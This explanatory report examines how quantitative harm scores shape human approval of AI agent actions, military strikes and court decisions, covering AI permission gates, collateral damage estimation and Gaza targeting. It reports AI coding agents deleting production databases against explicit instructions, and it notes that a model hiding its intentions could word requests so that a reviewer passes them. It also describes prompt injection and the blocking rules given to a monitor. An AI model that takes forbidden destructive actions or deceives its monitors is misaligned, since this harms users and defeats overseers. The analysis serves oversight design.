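# How quantitative harm estimates shape human authorization of consequential AI actions

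## What a harm estimate does in an approval decision

A harm estimate is a numerical forecast of how much harm an action will do, or how likely it is to do any. Armed forces calculate one before an air strike. Many courts consult one before they release a defendant to await trial, and some child protection agencies use one to choose which reports about families to investigate. More recently, software companies have begun to produce them for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run commands, send messages or move money. In all these settings, either a person with authority sees the number and decides whether the action goes ahead, or a rule determines this from the number.

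Suppose an AI agent cleaning up a company's customer records finds 4,000 accounts that look like duplicates and asks to delete them from the live production database. The engineer on duty gets a message with the command, buttons to approve or reject it, and the line "expected harm: low, 2 out of 10".

The action is the deletion, and the harm estimate is the 2. The message reached the engineer because a company rule lets actions that score 0 or 1 run at once, holds those that score 2 to 6 for an engineer, and blocks those that score 7 or more. Such a rule is a gate, and the scores at which the treatment changes, here 2 and 7, are its cut-offs. The engineer is the approver, the person whose permission the action needs. The outcome comes later. Nobody may miss the accounts, or the finance department may find at the end of the month that 300 of them belonged to people with unpaid refunds.

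An approval requirement is a gate only if something outside the agent enforces it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Those instructions were only text given to the agent, and no separate control blocked its command.

### Three jobs for the same number

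The engineer can treat the score of 2 as one piece of information. They read the command, check that last night's backup exists, open a few of the accounts and weigh the score along with what they find. They might refuse at 2 or approve at 6. To decide this way, they need more than a score and a button. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) say the prompt should show the operation, the system it would touch, the kinds of data involved and the earlier content that influenced the request. They also say it should let the approver narrow or edit the action as well as refuse it.

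A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a "high risk" rating from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, recounts that the state's Supreme Court let the sentence stand because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it. The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

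The company can also use the number to settle who must judge. In the example the 2 did this work before the engineer saw anything, since a 1 would have sent the deletion straight through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes a gate of this kind as a formula:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{action is irreversible} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, $\tau$ is the cut-off for it, $B$ is the amount the agent may spend without approval, and $\lor$ means "or". Any one condition is enough to send the request to a person. If the company lists deletions as irreversible, the engineer gets the request whatever the estimate. Surapani and colleagues likewise keep absolute prohibitions as fixed rules and use the risk score only to decide which permitted actions need extra approval or logging.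 The military's casualty cut-off (officially the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, NCV) is similar. A strike needs higher approval if the expected number of civilian casualties exceeds the cut-off.

When a harm estimate determines whether a request goes to a person for approval, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate, because the person who might have noticed the mistake never sees the request. An overestimate takes up a minute of an engineer's time.

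Finally, the number can replace human judgement. This is intended for actions below the lowest cut-off, since few people would want a prompt each time an agent reads a public web page. It can also happen when a person is supposed to decide. On the thirtieth request of the day, the engineer sees "low" and presses approve. The message and the log entry are the same as they would be after ten minutes of checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, found that 73 percent of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". That figure would include the engineer's approval whether or not the engineer had opened the accounts.

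*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. To find out whether they are a formality, it suggests measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or refuse proposals. It also suggests inserting test proposals that look harmless but are materially wrong, with a block that stops them before they take effect. Written records alone won't settle whether an approval was a formality. Rubel and colleagues concede that even the Loomis judge's stated reasons leave some doubt, because he may have been adding his own reasons for a conclusion he had already drawn from the score.

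### Four words for what can go right or wrong

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's judgements to be pulled towards a number they have already seen. A buyer who sees a price of $9,000 on a used car's windscreen will tend to offer more than if the price were $6,000, even knowing that the dealer expects to haggle. Similarly, an engineer who sees a harm estimate of "2" before reading the command may judge the harm "low" when they would have judged it "medium" had the field been blank.

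*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. For example, a driver follows the satnav down a farm track, past a road sign that would normally have made them turn back. The driver has stopped making a judgement, whereas an anchored person still makes one, though it is skewed.

*Laundering* is presenting a person's choice as the result of a number or procedure, so that nobody answers for it. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a department head who wants to abolish a subject. She hands the question to a committee whose members she knows oppose the subject, then tells the protesters that the committee decided.

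A person can delegate a decision without laundering it. Rubel and colleagues also imagine a department head who knows that any full committee would have a majority against the subject, since so few people in her department defend it. She leaves the question to a committee because she believes in departmental democracy. This isn't laundering, because she only has to account for setting up the committee, and she can do that honestly.

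The same test works for a gate. Suppose a manager had set the lower cut-off at 3 instead of 2, to spare the engineers interruptions, and the deletion had run at once. After the refunds vanished, the manager would be laundering by saying "the system rated it low", but not by saying "I chose 3, and this was my reason". Rubel and colleagues find a real case of laundering in Houston, where the school district dismissed teachers over scores from a proprietary formula. The district would not correct one teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for everyone. It told the teachers that they were ineffective, though the scores could not reliably establish this.

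*Calibration* is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. If harm estimates are well calibrated, about 10 percent of the actions given a 10 percent chance of harm do harm. Checking this takes many forecasts, so one deletion that goes well is almost no evidence of calibration. Nobody can check a rating of "2 out of 10" this way until someone says what frequency or amount of harm a 2 stands for.

### What "2 out of 10" measures

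Harm estimates come in several kinds that look alike on a screen. A *probability of harm* gives the chance that something bad happens and leaves out how bad. An *expected amount of harm* multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results:

$$E[H] = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Suppose one deletion has a 1 percent chance of destroying 4,000 records that the company needs, and another is certain to destroy 40. Both have an expected loss of 40 records, but if the company could retype 40 records and not 4,000, it has good reason to treat the two deletions differently.

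An *ordinal score* only puts actions in order. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. A higher number means a harder mineral, but the size of the steps between numbers has no meaning. In a harm score, a 2 might stand for an hour's repair and a 4 for a month's. Any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. Squaring every score turns the 2 into 4 and the 4 into 16, which changes "twice as harmful" to "four times as harmful" although the actions are the same.

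The phrase "expected harm: low, 2 out of 10" is therefore less informative than it sounds. Although it is labeled as expected harm, the 2 has no unit, so it is an ordinal score whose meaning depends on written benchmarks that the engineer can't see. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives such benchmarks for its 1-to-10 impact score, which rates maximum potential harm rather than expected harm. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation scores 10. On the 0-to-10 severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), deleting rows from a production database is the example of a 7. Anthropic used that scale to grade past sessions of its coding agent, not to gate live commands, but an engineer who had learned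 it would badly misread the 2.

An approval gate needs only the order of the scores, because it checks whether a score is above or below a cut-off. Averaging also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 3 and 3 average 3, while scores of 1 and 4 average 2.5, so the first pair looks worse. But if real harm grows with the cube of the score, the averages are 27 and 32.5, and the second pair is worse. Anthropic's autonomy study had Claude score the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10 and then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions, so its rankings depend on the steps between scores being roughly even. Stevens himself allowed that such averages often lead to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, attacking the use of his categories as a guide to statistical practice. Even if they are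 right, the claim that a 4 is twice a 2 needs evidence about the harms themselves.

A rating at the top of a risk scale does not mean the outcome is nearly certain. KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice* reports that 63 percent of released defendants in Kentucky's highest risk group for missing court did appear.

### How far strikes, courts and child protection resemble AI agents

Each part of the database example has a counterpart in older fields. A commander receives a collateral damage estimate, the military forecast of civilian harm from a planned strike, and a casualty cut-off determines whose approval the strike needs. A judge deciding on release may see the Public Safety Assessment. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* reports that the tool's developers built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Child protection staff see a score when they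 decide whether to investigate a report. These fields also have years of decisions that researchers can compare with later events, a record that mostly doesn't exist for agents.

The evidence about approvers carries over best to AI actions, because approvers are people in every case. Evidence about accuracy carries over poorly, since a good forecast of a bomb's effects is no reason to trust an agent's harm estimate of 2.

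One weakness of the comparison is speed. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental software company (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. Techzine traced the agent's access to a token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. A person can hardly read a prompt in nine seconds, so a harm estimate is useful here only if the command waits for the person to respond.

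Agents also generate far more decisions. Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, and its users approve 97 percent of the prompts. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI has an alternative that sends requests to an automated reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 10,000 actions produce 720 requests that would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer refuses 7, and 3 reach the user. Studies of a commander weighing one strike are little help in predicting how much attention a person will have left for the seven-hundredth request. But the volume of requests could also supply outcomes for checking calibration much faster than a court can.

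Most agent actions, unlike a strike, can be undone. Anthropic's autonomy study classed only 0.8 percent of tool calls as apparently irreversible. When the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) granted permissions, they cared about whether an action could be undone and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Wrongly approving an agent's action probably does less harm, in the typical case, than experience with strikes would suggest. But that experience may be a fair guide to the rare approval that does serious harm. A deletion is reversible only while a backup survives, and at PocketOS the backups were lost too.

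The last difference is that the estimate may come from the same kind of model that proposes the action, which has no good precedent in the older fields. A defendant can slant the answers to a COMPAS questionnaire but does not calculate the score. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex reviewer as "itself a Codex agent" with a narrower job, and in Anthropic's study Claude scored the risk of Claude's own tool calls. If a model mistakes live accounts for duplicates, a second copy reading the same records may well make the same mistake, and the score of 2 then adds little to the request. Separating the roles helps, because the reviewer does not have to finish the task. Trębacz and colleagues still warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks benign. Anthropic, which now has an automated check review most Claude Code commands by default, recommends that people review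 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

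## How militaries calculate expected civilian casualties

Before an air strike, an analyst may tell the commander to expect 5 civilian casualties if the attack happens at night and 2 if it happens by day. Unlike the "2 out of 10" on the engineer's screen, these numbers have a unit, and the analyst reached them by a written procedure that a colleague could repeat. One such procedure is public, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction to the US armed forces, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015). Defense Daily describes its replacement, 3160.01C, as classified, so this section explains the December 2015 method, and some details may have changed.

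The forecast matters legally because the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In an article for Just Security, a law and policy website, writers who have served in military operations stress that this test depends on what the attacker knew, or should have known, beforehand. A strike that kills more civilians than forecast can still be lawful if the forecast was reasonable.

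Planners using the US method answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them? If not, how many casualties should planners expect? And is that number excessive, or high enough that a more senior commander must decide? Most of the procedure deals with the third question, and for many strikes planners never reach the casualty estimate.

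### The radius and the hazard area

The calculation starts with the *collateral effects radius*, the distance from a weapon's point of impact within which the risk to bystanders or buildings is higher than a chosen limit. Analysts look it up in tables that a technical group compiles from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. The group rounds the values up to be cautious.

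The radius has to allow for a bomb that lands in the wrong place as well as for the size of the explosion. A bomb can miss because its guidance is imperfect or because the target's coordinates are slightly off. The method describes each error by the radius of a circle that should contain 90 percent of cases, and combines the two like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$TE_{90} = \sqrt{CE_{90}^2 + TLE_{90}^2}$$

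Here $CE_{90}$ is the delivery error, $TLE_{90}$ is the target location error and $TE_{90}$ is the total. If 90 percent of bombs land within 12 metres of the aim point, and the coordinates are accurate to within 5 metres 90 percent of the time, the total error is 13 metres. The tables combine the total error with the reach of the warhead's blast or fragments.

The analyst measures the radius outward from the aim point, or from the outline of a large target, to mark the *collateral hazard area*. If this area contains no civilians or civilian buildings, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next of five levels.

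### Levels 1 to 4: getting civilians out of the hazard area

Level 1 uses a single radius, large enough for nearly every conventional US weapon. The analyst searches recent imagery of the hazard area for anything civilian. Every structure counts unless it is plainly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building with no roof. If the newest image is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. A "low" estimate at this level lets the commander use almost any conventional weapon.

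At level 2 the commander can use only precision-guided weapons, which land closer to their targets and so have a smaller radius. Level 3 specifies the warhead and fuse. A delay fuse lets a bomb penetrate the ground or the target building before it explodes, so that earth or walls stop many of the fragments.

For these three levels, the limit is a 10 percent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. Anyone outside the hazard area should face a lower risk, but perhaps not much lower. If twenty people are waiting for a bus just beyond the edge, and each has nearly a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, the expected number of serious wounds is nearly 2. The estimate is still "low", and the commander sees no casualty figure. The true risk at the edge is probably smaller because the tables are rounded up, but "low" describes the risk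 to each person, and the commander can learn little from it about how many people share that risk.

Level 4 instead assumes that people are indoors, where walls give some protection from fragments and the main danger is the building collapsing on them. The bomb must normally have a delay fuse. The analyst looks up a radius for the nearby buildings' type of construction, or uses an average value if the type is unknown. The limit is now less than 1 percent structural damage from blast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this limit in one passage as an amount of damage and in others as a probability of damage, which is a different quantity. They also concede that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although troops have seen that it is a significant hazard to civilians.

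Every restriction on a strike has drawbacks. A buried bomb may fail to destroy the target, and the approach that is safest for people nearby may take the aircraft over air defences. Commanders therefore weigh the risk to civilians against the risks to the mission and to their own forces, and the method does not require them to choose the option with the lowest civilian casualty estimate.

### Level 5: counting casualties

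A strike reaches level 5 when the earlier levels have failed to clear the hazard area. Some strikes always reach level 5, including any attack on a *dual-use* target, which serves both civilians and the military.

For each affected building, the analyst multiplies length by width by the number of floors, then estimates to the nearest 5 percent how much of the building lies inside the radius. This gives the affected floor area. A second table gives the number of people per 1,000 square feet for each type of building, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The instruction contains this table only as a blank form, since each regional command supplies figures for its own countries. The casualty estimate for one building is then

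$$CE = \frac{\text{affected square feet}}{1{,}000} \times \text{people per 1,000 square feet} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

The casualty factor is in effect the share of those people the weapon will kill or injure, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors and for people in the affected part of a dual-use target. For an ordinary building nearby, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building lies only in the outer half. The analyst adds up the estimates for the buildings, adds any human shields, and rounds up to a whole number.

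In this example, which uses invented figures, an apartment building stands beside a weapons store. The building is 60 feet long, 30 feet deep and two storeys high, so it has 3,600 square feet of floor space. Its near wall is 80 feet from the aim point and its far wall is 110 feet away. The building holds 5 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 during the day. The casualty cut-off is 10.

The first bomb considered has a radius of 200 feet. The whole building is within that radius, and its near wall is within the inner half, or 100 feet, so the factor is 1.0. The estimate for a night attack is 3.6 × 5 × 1.0 = 18, which is over the cut-off. A smaller bomb has a radius of 150 feet. The building is still entirely within the radius, but the inner half now ends at 75 feet, just short of the near wall. The factor falls to 0.25 and the estimate to 4.5, which the analyst rounds up to 5.

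| | Larger bomb (factor 1.0) | Smaller bomb (factor 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Night, 5 people per 1,000 sq ft | 18, above the cut-off | 5, below it |
| Day, 2 people per 1,000 sq ft | 8, below the cut-off | 2, below it |

Under this method, a strike is "low" if the estimate is at or below the cut-off at any time of day. For the larger bomb, the analyst adds the words "Day attack only", and a commander who needs that bomb can wait for morning. If the estimates for every period are above the cut-off, the strike is "high" and needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated the decision.

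The method is designed to encourage this kind of search, which can protect people because a smaller bomb does less damage and fewer people are at home in the morning. But part of the fall from 18 to 5 comes from the jump between the two casualty factors. With the larger bomb, the night estimate is 18 if the near wall is 99 feet from the aim point and 5 if it is 101 feet away. Moving the aim point 25 feet farther away would also lower the estimate to 5, with the same bomb at the same hour.

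The estimate also depends on choices unrelated to the weapon. An analyst can use the radius for the nearest civilian building or for the weakest one in the area, and using the weakest may produce a higher estimate. The density table has separate rows for middle-class and slum housing, so someone must decide which kind a street has. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want analysts to be consistent and to report their assumptions. Consistency and reporting matter most when the first estimate is just above the cut-off, because the analyst then has much more reason to recheck the assumptions that raised it than those that lowered it.

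Several parts of the formula raise the estimate. The densities start from standard maximum values for each activity, and the factor of 1.0 treats everyone in the affected area as a casualty. The result is therefore closer to a cautious guess about a strike that goes to plan than to expected harm, which would be an average over all the ways the strike could turn out.

Observation takes precedence over the table's standard densities. If a drone crew has watched the apartments for a week and knows that most of the residents work night shifts, the analyst must use that information instead. Just Security describes this tailoring as routine. It improves the estimate but also makes it valid for less time, because the observed pattern can change.

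### What the number leaves out

The apartments were next to a weapons store, but the estimate of 5 does not include casualties from those weapons exploding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition or fuel, because nobody can measure or predict them consistently. They say commanders should "remain cognizant" of the danger.

The method also assumes that weapons work as designed. It doesn't account for guidance failures, a pilot's change of tactics, or people passing by in cars or on foot whose presence the analyst can't predict with reasonable certainty. Analysts should count people at a parade or in rush-hour traffic if they have intelligence about it. The radii assume soft soil and rolling ground, and the danger can extend much further on flat, open terrain.

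The instruction requires no estimate for attacks with tank guns, or with aircraft cannon and rockets up to 105 millimetres, on the ground that the risk comes from where the rounds scatter and not from their explosive power. Commanders must still apply the law of armed conflict to these attacks.

The most important omission is the chance that the target has been misidentified, even though, according to a footnote, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification." The analyst confirms that someone else has identified the target, then calculates as if the identification were correct. If intelligence officers have mistaken a family's house for a command post, and nobody has classed it as dual-use, the estimate includes the neighbours but not the family.

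A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let $m$ be the chance that the target is the wrong one. The harm that a commander should expect is

$$E[H] = (1-m)\,E[H \mid \text{right target}] + m\,E[H \mid \text{wrong target}]$$

The collateral damage estimate covers only the casualties expected if the target is correctly identified, $E[H \mid \text{right target}]$. Suppose this estimate is 0, but there is a 5 percent chance of misidentification, and a strike on the wrong house would kill or injure 20 people. The commander should expect 1 casualty on average, although the figure on the form is 0. Better blast tables would not close that gap, because the estimate leaves out the chance of misidentification.

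Under the instruction, analysts must tell the commander, aloud or on the target graphic, about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the steps they took to reduce harm, and about how good the supporting information is. They must never present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". However, the summary line at the end of the procedure has spaces for the level, "low" or "high", the weapon, its restrictions and the casualty estimate for each time of day, but none for a range or a margin of error. A commander who reads only this line, without a good briefing, won't know that an estimate of 5 casualties might be 0 or 30.

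### Estimates made in the field

Certified analysts in an operations centre prepare the formal estimates described above. When a target may disappear within minutes, or troops are under fire, someone nearer the fighting makes a *field estimate* instead, such as the aircrew, an artillery observer or a joint terminal attack controller, who directs aircraft from the ground. A field estimate is usually a spoken judgement, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call it a degraded, riskier form of the method.

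The conditions are that the person should use the same concepts and tables, the approval chain should include a certified analyst, and there should be a record for later review. Level 4, which involves analyzing the construction of each nearby building, is normally not allowed. Under the instruction, the method does not limit a unit's right to defend itself and should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

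Time pressure therefore makes the forecast worse when civilians are in the most danger, as the Just Security article acknowledges. The article also says that many of the procedures, which grew out of counter-insurgency campaigns, would probably be unworkable in a war against an equal opponent. A commander with one target and a week to watch it has time for the full calculation, but one with hundreds of targets a day has to cut back on part of it. In Gaza, that part was the information about who was inside the building.

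### The phone-based estimate in Gaza

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes how Israeli intelligence officers estimated how many civilians were in a building early in the war that began in October 2023. At their most careful, they hacked the target's phone to listen to the people around it, or traced the phones of everyone who had lived in the building before the war. Tracing could take more than an hour per building. Officers without better data routinely used a much quicker method, according to 17 soldiers and officials.

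The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It counted the working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents had stayed. Officers then assumed that the people in any given building had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector:

$$\text{people in building} = \text{pre-war residents} \times \text{share of sector still present}$$

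Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the practice, gives an example in which half of a neighbourhood's residents have left, so a building that used to house ten people is presumed to hold five.

Statistics of this sort can be more accurate than conventional intelligence. According to the same article, Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Spies had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But the Allies wanted a national total, while an officer planning a strike needs a figure for one building. An estimate for that building can be badly wrong even when it is based on a correct total for the neighbourhood.

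If a sector has ten buildings with ten residents each and half the residents leave, accurate phone data will show that fifty people remain. The method then assigns five to each building. But suppose the fifty have crowded into two buildings, 25 in each, because those have a basement or a working well. The estimate is still correct for the sector, but it is 20 people too low for each of the two occupied buildings and five too high for each of the eight empty ones.

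Such errors don't cancel out over many strikes if the military is looking for people. The estimate is too high for the eight empty buildings and too low for the two full ones, but a militant who has stayed in the sector is in one of those two. A strike on that militant at home endangers 24 other people, while the officer approving it has seen an estimate of 5.

On November 16, 2023, the Israeli military bombed a three-storey house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The military told the Times that it was aiming at a tunnel. Two surviving brothers told Kingsley that dozens of relatives had moved in since the war began and that 52 people were in the house when the bomb fell. By their count, at least 42 died. Because the surrounding area was largely empty, the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians.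 Even if every resident of Zeitoun had stayed, the estimate would have been only 16, because the formula starts from the number of people who lived in the house before the war and does not add those who moved in later.

The sector figures also had problems. A phone with no power or network looks the same as a phone whose owner has left, and Gaza lost all phone reception several hours before the Malaka strike. Human Rights Watch (2024) adds that cell towers locate phones only roughly, and that damage to the network made the locations even less accurate. In May 2024 the organisation found population figures for all 620 blocks in data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, though the data appeared to include material for projecting civilian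 harm.

The legal analysis in Just Security also raises the question of whether the method allows for young children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who may not carry phones. This objection is weaker for children, because the method compares phone use with its pre-war level. If a family of six leaves with its two phones, phone use falls in proportion to the population. The objection is stronger for people who were less able to flee than their neighbours. If the phone owners go south and a grandmother without a phone stays behind, the estimated share of people remaining will be too low.

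Estimates also went out of date. In mid-November 2023, a strike meant to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad came seven hours after the last check on him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. From that month, officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy, and Israeli air force analysts asked colleagues to use more drone surveillance. Fortune (2024) summarised an account by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, whose sources likewise said that some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building. The Israeli military did not answer the Times's questions about the model, but said that its methods comply with the law.

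Part of the same criticism applies to the US method. Its density table also gives averages, and an analyst who looked up "multi-family unit, night" would also have missed the relatives in the Malaka house. The Israeli formula is more specific in one respect, since it starts from the residents of the actual building. The main difference is that US analysts, under the instruction, must look for patterns of life and replace the average when they have better information. Israeli officers could do the same, and sometimes did, but according to Kingsley they often lacked the time or resources, especially for low-ranking targets. The analysis in Just Security disputes that they lacked the resources, given that Israel had drones over the whole territory day and night. It supports keeping the statistical estimate, but only alongside surveillance before the strike and a casualty count afterwards.

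### Software and AI in the estimate

Software has helped with these calculations for years. The 2015 instruction allowed analysts to work by hand or use an automated tool, but warned that such tools give valid results only if the locations of protected sites are accurate. Coordinates taken from coarser satellite images were not accurate enough. If a hospital were plotted 50 metres from its true position, it could appear to be outside the hazard area, and the software would return "low" with no indication of the error.

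Newer products are designed to give better information about who and what is near the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two from Palantir, a data technology company that supplies the US military. One, the Collateral Concern Check, searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may gather. It always uses the US list of protected sites. The user chooses the other data sources, the size of the circle and how many checks a target must go through.

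This check largely automates the search that analysts make at level 1. The US Air Force uses the second product, Target Workbench, which has optional AI tools that look for signs of civilians in photographs, videos, aid workers' reports and social media posts, material too extensive for people to review in time. At a demonstration in June 2025, Palantir engineer Esteban Burgos-Herrera said it could help track "transient civilian presences", the passers-by whom the 2015 method leaves out. An analyst confirms or rejects each detection before it goes into the check.

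This would fill a real gap if the detections are accurate, but that is hard to judge because the Palantir engineers quoted in the article gave no error rates. An analyst can see a false detection on the screen and reject it, but if the system misses a family, nothing appears for the analyst to check. The empty map may even look more trustworthy than it did before, because a machine has now searched far more sources than a person could.

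None of this deals with misidentification, and AI is now used to identify targets too. Human Rights Watch reports that an Israeli system called Lavender scores residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and that officers reportedly set the threshold above which a person can become a target. That score relates to $m$ in the equation above, while the phone model estimates the harm if the target is correctly identified. Three officers told Kingsley that some units treated a listing in Lavender as sufficient confirmation. The Israeli military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the list alone.

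AI tools also appeal to militaries because they are fast. In June 2025 a US Air Force squadron in Nevada tested one that makes recommendations to teams working on targets that appear at short notice, when the teams may otherwise have only a rough field estimate. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries harm fewer civilians, but she saw a tension between working that fast and checking thoroughly who is near the target. A commander could use the time saved on each estimate to check it more carefully or to approve more strikes. David Deptula, a retired general who welcomes the tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan, doubts that they would apply in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day.

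## How AI agents' actions are scored for risk

A military analyst can look up how many people a building holds at night, but no such table exists for an AI agent's next command, which might read a file, delete a database or wire money. Developers who build a system that decides which actions need approval have to base the score on something else, such as a list of action types, an average of several ratings, another model's opinion of the request, or a model trained on examples of harm. These scores often look like the analyst's estimate of 5 casualties, but few of them have a unit.

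### Tiers fixed in advance

The simplest gate depends only on the type of action, and someone decides beforehand how to treat each type. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that begins this way. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go on to a further check. In OpenAI's Codex, commands run freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox, and a command that needs to leave it requires approval.

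Fixed tiers are fast and predictable, and an agent can't change them by arguing, but they work badly when one type of action covers many different things. A rule that allows Python scripts allows anything a script can do, including deleting 4,000 customer accounts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Claude Code suspends broad rules like this one when a user enters auto mode, though Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

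A tier can also come from a formula. *Recursive Governance* sorts an agent's tools into four severity classes, gives each class $s$ a weight $w_s$, and adds up the weights of the $n_s$ tools in each class, up to a ceiling:

$$\mathcal{T} = \min\Big(\sum_s w_s n_s,\; T_{\max}\Big)$$

Without the ceiling, fifty harmless look-up tools could outweigh a single tool that executes trades. But the score depends only on the agent and its declared tools, so it is the same whether the agent is about to delete one row or the whole table. Like any tier, it gives a rank, not the frequency or amount of harm.

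### Weighted scores

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a score for each action. A language model reads the action and its circumstances, picks out the dimensions of risk that apply, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and rates the action from 0 to 1 on each. People can correct the dimensions and the ratings. The framework then takes a weighted average, called the gamma score:

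$$\gamma = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d u_d \sum_c p_{c|d}\, s_{c,d}}{\sum_d u_d}$$

Here $s_{c,d}$ is the rating on dimension $d$ in context $c$, $u_d$ is that dimension's weight, and $p_{c|d}$ is the context's weight within that dimension. In a sample set of cut-offs, actions below 30 run automatically, those from 30 to 60 get some safeguard, and those above 60 go to a person. In the worked example, a web agent is about to submit a user's details to an unfamiliar site. The action is rated 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility, and scores 58 overall. The agent therefore pauses, confirms which email address to use and verifies the user before it submits the form.

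An average can hide a high risk on one dimension. Suppose the account deletion rates 1.0 on reversibility, because no backup exists, and 0.1 on four other dimensions of equal weight. Its gamma score is 28, so under the sample cut-offs it runs immediately. To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra calculate how unevenly the risk is spread and recommend reviewing the outliers when a low score comes with a high variance. They also allow fixed rules to override the score. But the sample cut-offs use only the average, so a company that copied them would have to add these protections itself.

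The weights can have a similar effect. One suggested split assigns 50 percent to universal dimensions, 40 percent to industry-specific dimensions and 10 percent to risks specific to the action. A danger that appears only in the last group could then raise the score by at most 10 points. The universal dimensions come from a survey of eleven governance frameworks, in which accountability, transparency and fairness were the most common themes. How often a theme appears in policy documents is not evidence that it predicts which commands do damage.

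AURA also stores past scores and decisions. If a user regularly approves sign-ups after a notification, the agent can complete later low-risk sign-ups without asking. This saves interruptions, but if the user approved the earlier sign-ups without reading the notifications, their habit has weakened human oversight.

A gamma score of 58 is a weighted average of subjective ratings, mostly a model's, not a 58 percent chance of harm or an amount of harm. Satta Chiris and Mishra report no comparison of the scores with later harm, so it is unknown whether actions that score 58 turn out worse than actions that score 40.

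### A model that judges the action in context

When the fixed tiers of Claude Code's auto mode don't settle a request, a second language model, the classifier, determines whether to block the action. The version Anthropic describes used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, so current error rates may differ.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Software strips out the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also strips out tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions there (a *prompt injection*). Before the agent reads those results, a separate probe scans them for prompt injections.

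In the first pass, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. It reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, only if the first pass flags the action. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The instructions then set out some narrow exceptions and how to judge what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised.

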